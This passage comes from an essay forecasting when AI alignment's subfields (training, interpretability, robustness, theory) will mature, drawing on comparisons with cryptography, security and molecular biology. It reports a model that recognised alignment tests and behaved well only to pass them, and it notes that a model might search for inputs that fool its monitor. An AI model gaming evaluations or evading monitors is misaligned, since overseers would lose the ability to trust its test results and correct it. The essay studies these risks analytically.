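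Attacks on image networks are easy to find. Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker uses the same procedure to adjust the image instead, so that the errors increase. In principle, this makes defences easy to check, but published defences kept failing. One, presented at a leading security conference, seemed to make a network more accurate under attack. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing a single character in the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

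The best defences did improve for a while. In 2020 researchers introduced a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and the best scores against it rose roughly steadily. Extending that trend in 2020 would have given a forecast of about 90% accuracy by the time of the talk, but the scores levelled off, and the forecast would have been badly wrong within four years.

Carlini expects language models to be harder than image models in one respect. For images, the goal is to give the right label, but nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a language model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Carlini agreed with a suggestion that text might be easier to defend because it offers an attacker fewer options. But he could test an image defence in two days, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

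Testing has improved since then. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target, with an automated system tested on its biological-weapons filters. This partly answers Carlini's worry that people would have to search for flaws by hand. But a better search can still miss an attack, so it doesn't give him what he had for images, a quick way to tell that a defence works.

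Robustness research has had a usable standard of success for images for years, but it has none for language models. Carlini's "pre-Shannon" verdict rested partly on how poorly that image standard captures what people notice. The subfield is clearly self-sustaining, but its methods do not yet withstand a determined attacker.

### Theory

Alignment theorists try to define what it would mean for a system to be aligned, or to prove when training will produce such a system. Their subfield is the oldest in alignment, if "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) marks its start, and the least mature. It has no agreed standard of success and no methods that an engineer could apply. It has about a dozen full-time staff, too few to sustain itself.

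Basic terms are still unsettled. Researchers often use "circuit" to mean a group of connected neurons that performs some task. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) tried to explain how training favours some circuits over others, the way natural selection favours some organisms. The predictions turned out to depend heavily on what counts as a circuit. The essay concludes that such definitions, which had looked like details, are the main source of confusion.

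Theory could also speed up more than the other parts. AI systems are now very good at proving theorems, so progress might be fast once someone states the right ones. But finding a good definition took cryptographers 35 years from Shannon's paper, and they could not have used a computer to confirm that they had found it.

### Giving each part its own match

In the bundle model, each subfield can have its own comparison. Training methods resemble the software technologies that Redwine and Riddle studied. Interpretability resembles molecular biology, robustness resembles computer security, and theory resembles cryptography. The next table takes a plausible starting year and adds the time each of these took to reach dependable practice.

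| Part | Start | Comparison | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2017 | Software technologies | 15–20 | 2032–2037 |
| Theory | 2001 | Cryptography, Shannon to AES | 52 | 2053 |
| Interpretability | 2014 | Molecular biology, name to insulin | 44 | 2058 |
| Robustness | 2013 | Computer security | more than 56 | after 2069 |

Training starts with the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback, and interpretability with an early study that visualised what a network's units detect.

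None of these dates is very reliable. Their order is more reliable because it largely matches what happened in 2025 and 2026, when researchers made quick gains in training and slow ones in robustness. The exception is theory, whose date comes before interpretability's only because the count starts so early.

The bundle model also makes reference-class tennis worse in one way. People now have four comparisons to argue about instead of one, so someone who wants a particular answer has four chances to adjust the result. But each argument is narrower, and it is easier to discuss whether robustness resembles computer security than whether all of alignment does.

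### Whether one part can replace another

If safety needs all four parts, alignment would mature after 2069, according to the table. If good training methods are enough, it could mature in the 2030s.

A case from 2025 suggests that training alone isn't enough. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When interpretability researchers found the internal pattern that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

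Developers thus need a way to train a model and a way to check the result, but they may have a choice of checks. If behavioural tests stop working, interpretability might replace them, as it partly did here. Suppose training, behavioural testing and interpretability each have an independent 50% chance of being good enough within 15 years, and either check is sufficient. The chance of success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = 37.5%, three times the 12.5% chance if all three were needed.

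Alignment researchers may be able to avoid part of the robustness problem. Carlini advised them to choose a problem that doesn't also require solving adversarial examples, because otherwise "you're going to lose". A company could follow this advice by letting only trusted staff use a model and keeping text from strangers away from it, but it couldn't do this for an assistant that reads web pages. Even the restricted model would pose some risk, because it might itself search for inputs that fool the system monitoring it.

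Theory is probably the easiest part to do without, since people rely on AES without a proof that it is secure. But relying on a method without a proof requires that experts have had time to attack it and that they agree on what would count as a break.

### The case for one field

People who treat alignment as one field point out that the same researchers work on several parts of it. Chris Olah, who pioneered the study of circuits, co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, which is about training. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger also co-wrote it. A new idea in one subfield can therefore reach the others quickly.

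Subfields that share people can still mature at different times, though. Cryptography and computer security have shared researchers and adversaries for fifty years, but only cryptography has reached an agreed standard of success, and it did so decades ago.

A better argument is that the parts share an unsolved problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger worries that people may be unable to judge what systems smarter than themselves are doing. That would be an obstacle for every part. Trainers could not tell which behaviour to reward, and interpretability researchers could not easily confirm an explanation of reasoning they don't follow. No part will mature for the systems that matter most unless somebody solves this problem, after which several may mature together.

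The parts also depend on each other's results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave two models identical alignment training after first training them on different documents about how they should behave. The models ended up with different values. So to predict what alignment training will do, a developer has to know something about what the model has already learned, as well as what is in the training data.

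Recent history fits the bundle model better. From 2020 to 2024, the best defences for image networks barely improved, while training from human feedback went from research to products with millions of users. The shared core could matter more over the next ten or fifteen years, because it will be harder to avoid as systems become more capable. A forecaster might reasonably use a low q for today's models and a high q for systems far beyond human ability.

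### Whether alignment is pre-paradigmatic

Some alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a mature science has a paradigm, meaning shared assumptions and model solutions that researchers use to decide which problems to work on and what a good answer looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each argue from their own foundations. Kuhn's examples include research on electricity in the early 18th century, when almost every leading experimenter had a different view of what electricity was.

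If the label is right, a forecaster learns little from counting the years since 2001 or 2016, because a later generation could discard most of the work done so far. This is also part of why Soares thinks alignment researchers don't stack.

The dispute over neurons is good evidence for the label. For several years much of the field built tools on the assumption that neurons were unreadable, and some of its founders now think that was a mistake. Tigges and colleagues describe the problem in Kuhn's vocabulary. They write that if researchers must transform a network before studying it, "normal science" cannot begin until that step is done, but they and Cammarata think it can begin now.

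People who reject the label, or think it matters less than it seems to, have two main replies. The first is that alignment researchers are not unusual in having to solve a problem before the dangerous systems exist to study. Theory has often come before observation in science, and Apollo's engineers had to design a Moon landing before anyone had attempted one. The second is that work on training already looks like normal science. Researchers have standard tests and known failures, and the remaining problems are routine enough that an AI system made progress on all ten that Anthropic gave it.

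Both sides are partly right, because they tend to mean different parts of alignment. "Pre-paradigmatic" is a good description of theory but a rather poor one of training. Robustness is a different case, because researchers working on images had roughly what a paradigm is supposed to provide, including an agreed goal, a standard attack and thousands of papers, and they still got stuck. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that alignment will mature soon after its researchers agree on a framework.

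### A test from co-authorship

Whether a field has come together depends partly on who works with whom. In "Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks" (2009), Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur proposed measuring this by mapping the authors in a field and linking any two who had written a paper together. Each of the eight scientific fields they mapped began as small separate groups. As a field developed, the groups merged until one connected network contained most of the authors.

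The change can be sudden, for reasons that a simple model makes clear. Suppose authors form links at random and have k co-authors each on average. The share S of authors in the largest connected group then satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−kS).

If k is below 1, the only solution is zero, so no group contains more than a negligible share of a large field. At k = 1.5 the largest group contains 58% of authors, and at k = 2 it contains 80%. A modest increase in collaboration can therefore connect most of a field. Bettencourt and his colleagues link this to Kuhn's ideas, since people find it easier to write papers together once they share concepts and techniques.

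If alignment is one field, the test should find a single large network that includes trainers, interpretability researchers, robustness researchers and theorists. If it is a bundle of subfields, the test should find several networks with few links between them.

The closest study so far is *Mind the Gap!* (2025), which analysed 6,442 papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. This is a clear sign that safety and ethics are two communities, but the study did not divide AI safety into the four parts, so it doesn't show whether safety itself is one community or several.

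Large companies would complicate such a study. *Teaching Claude Why* has eleven authors, so it creates 55 links, several between people known for different kinds of work. Those links may exist because Anthropic employs all eleven, rather than because training and interpretability now share a framework. A fairer version would count only papers whose authors work at different organisations. It would also have to include blog posts, since much of the 2026 argument over neurons took place there.
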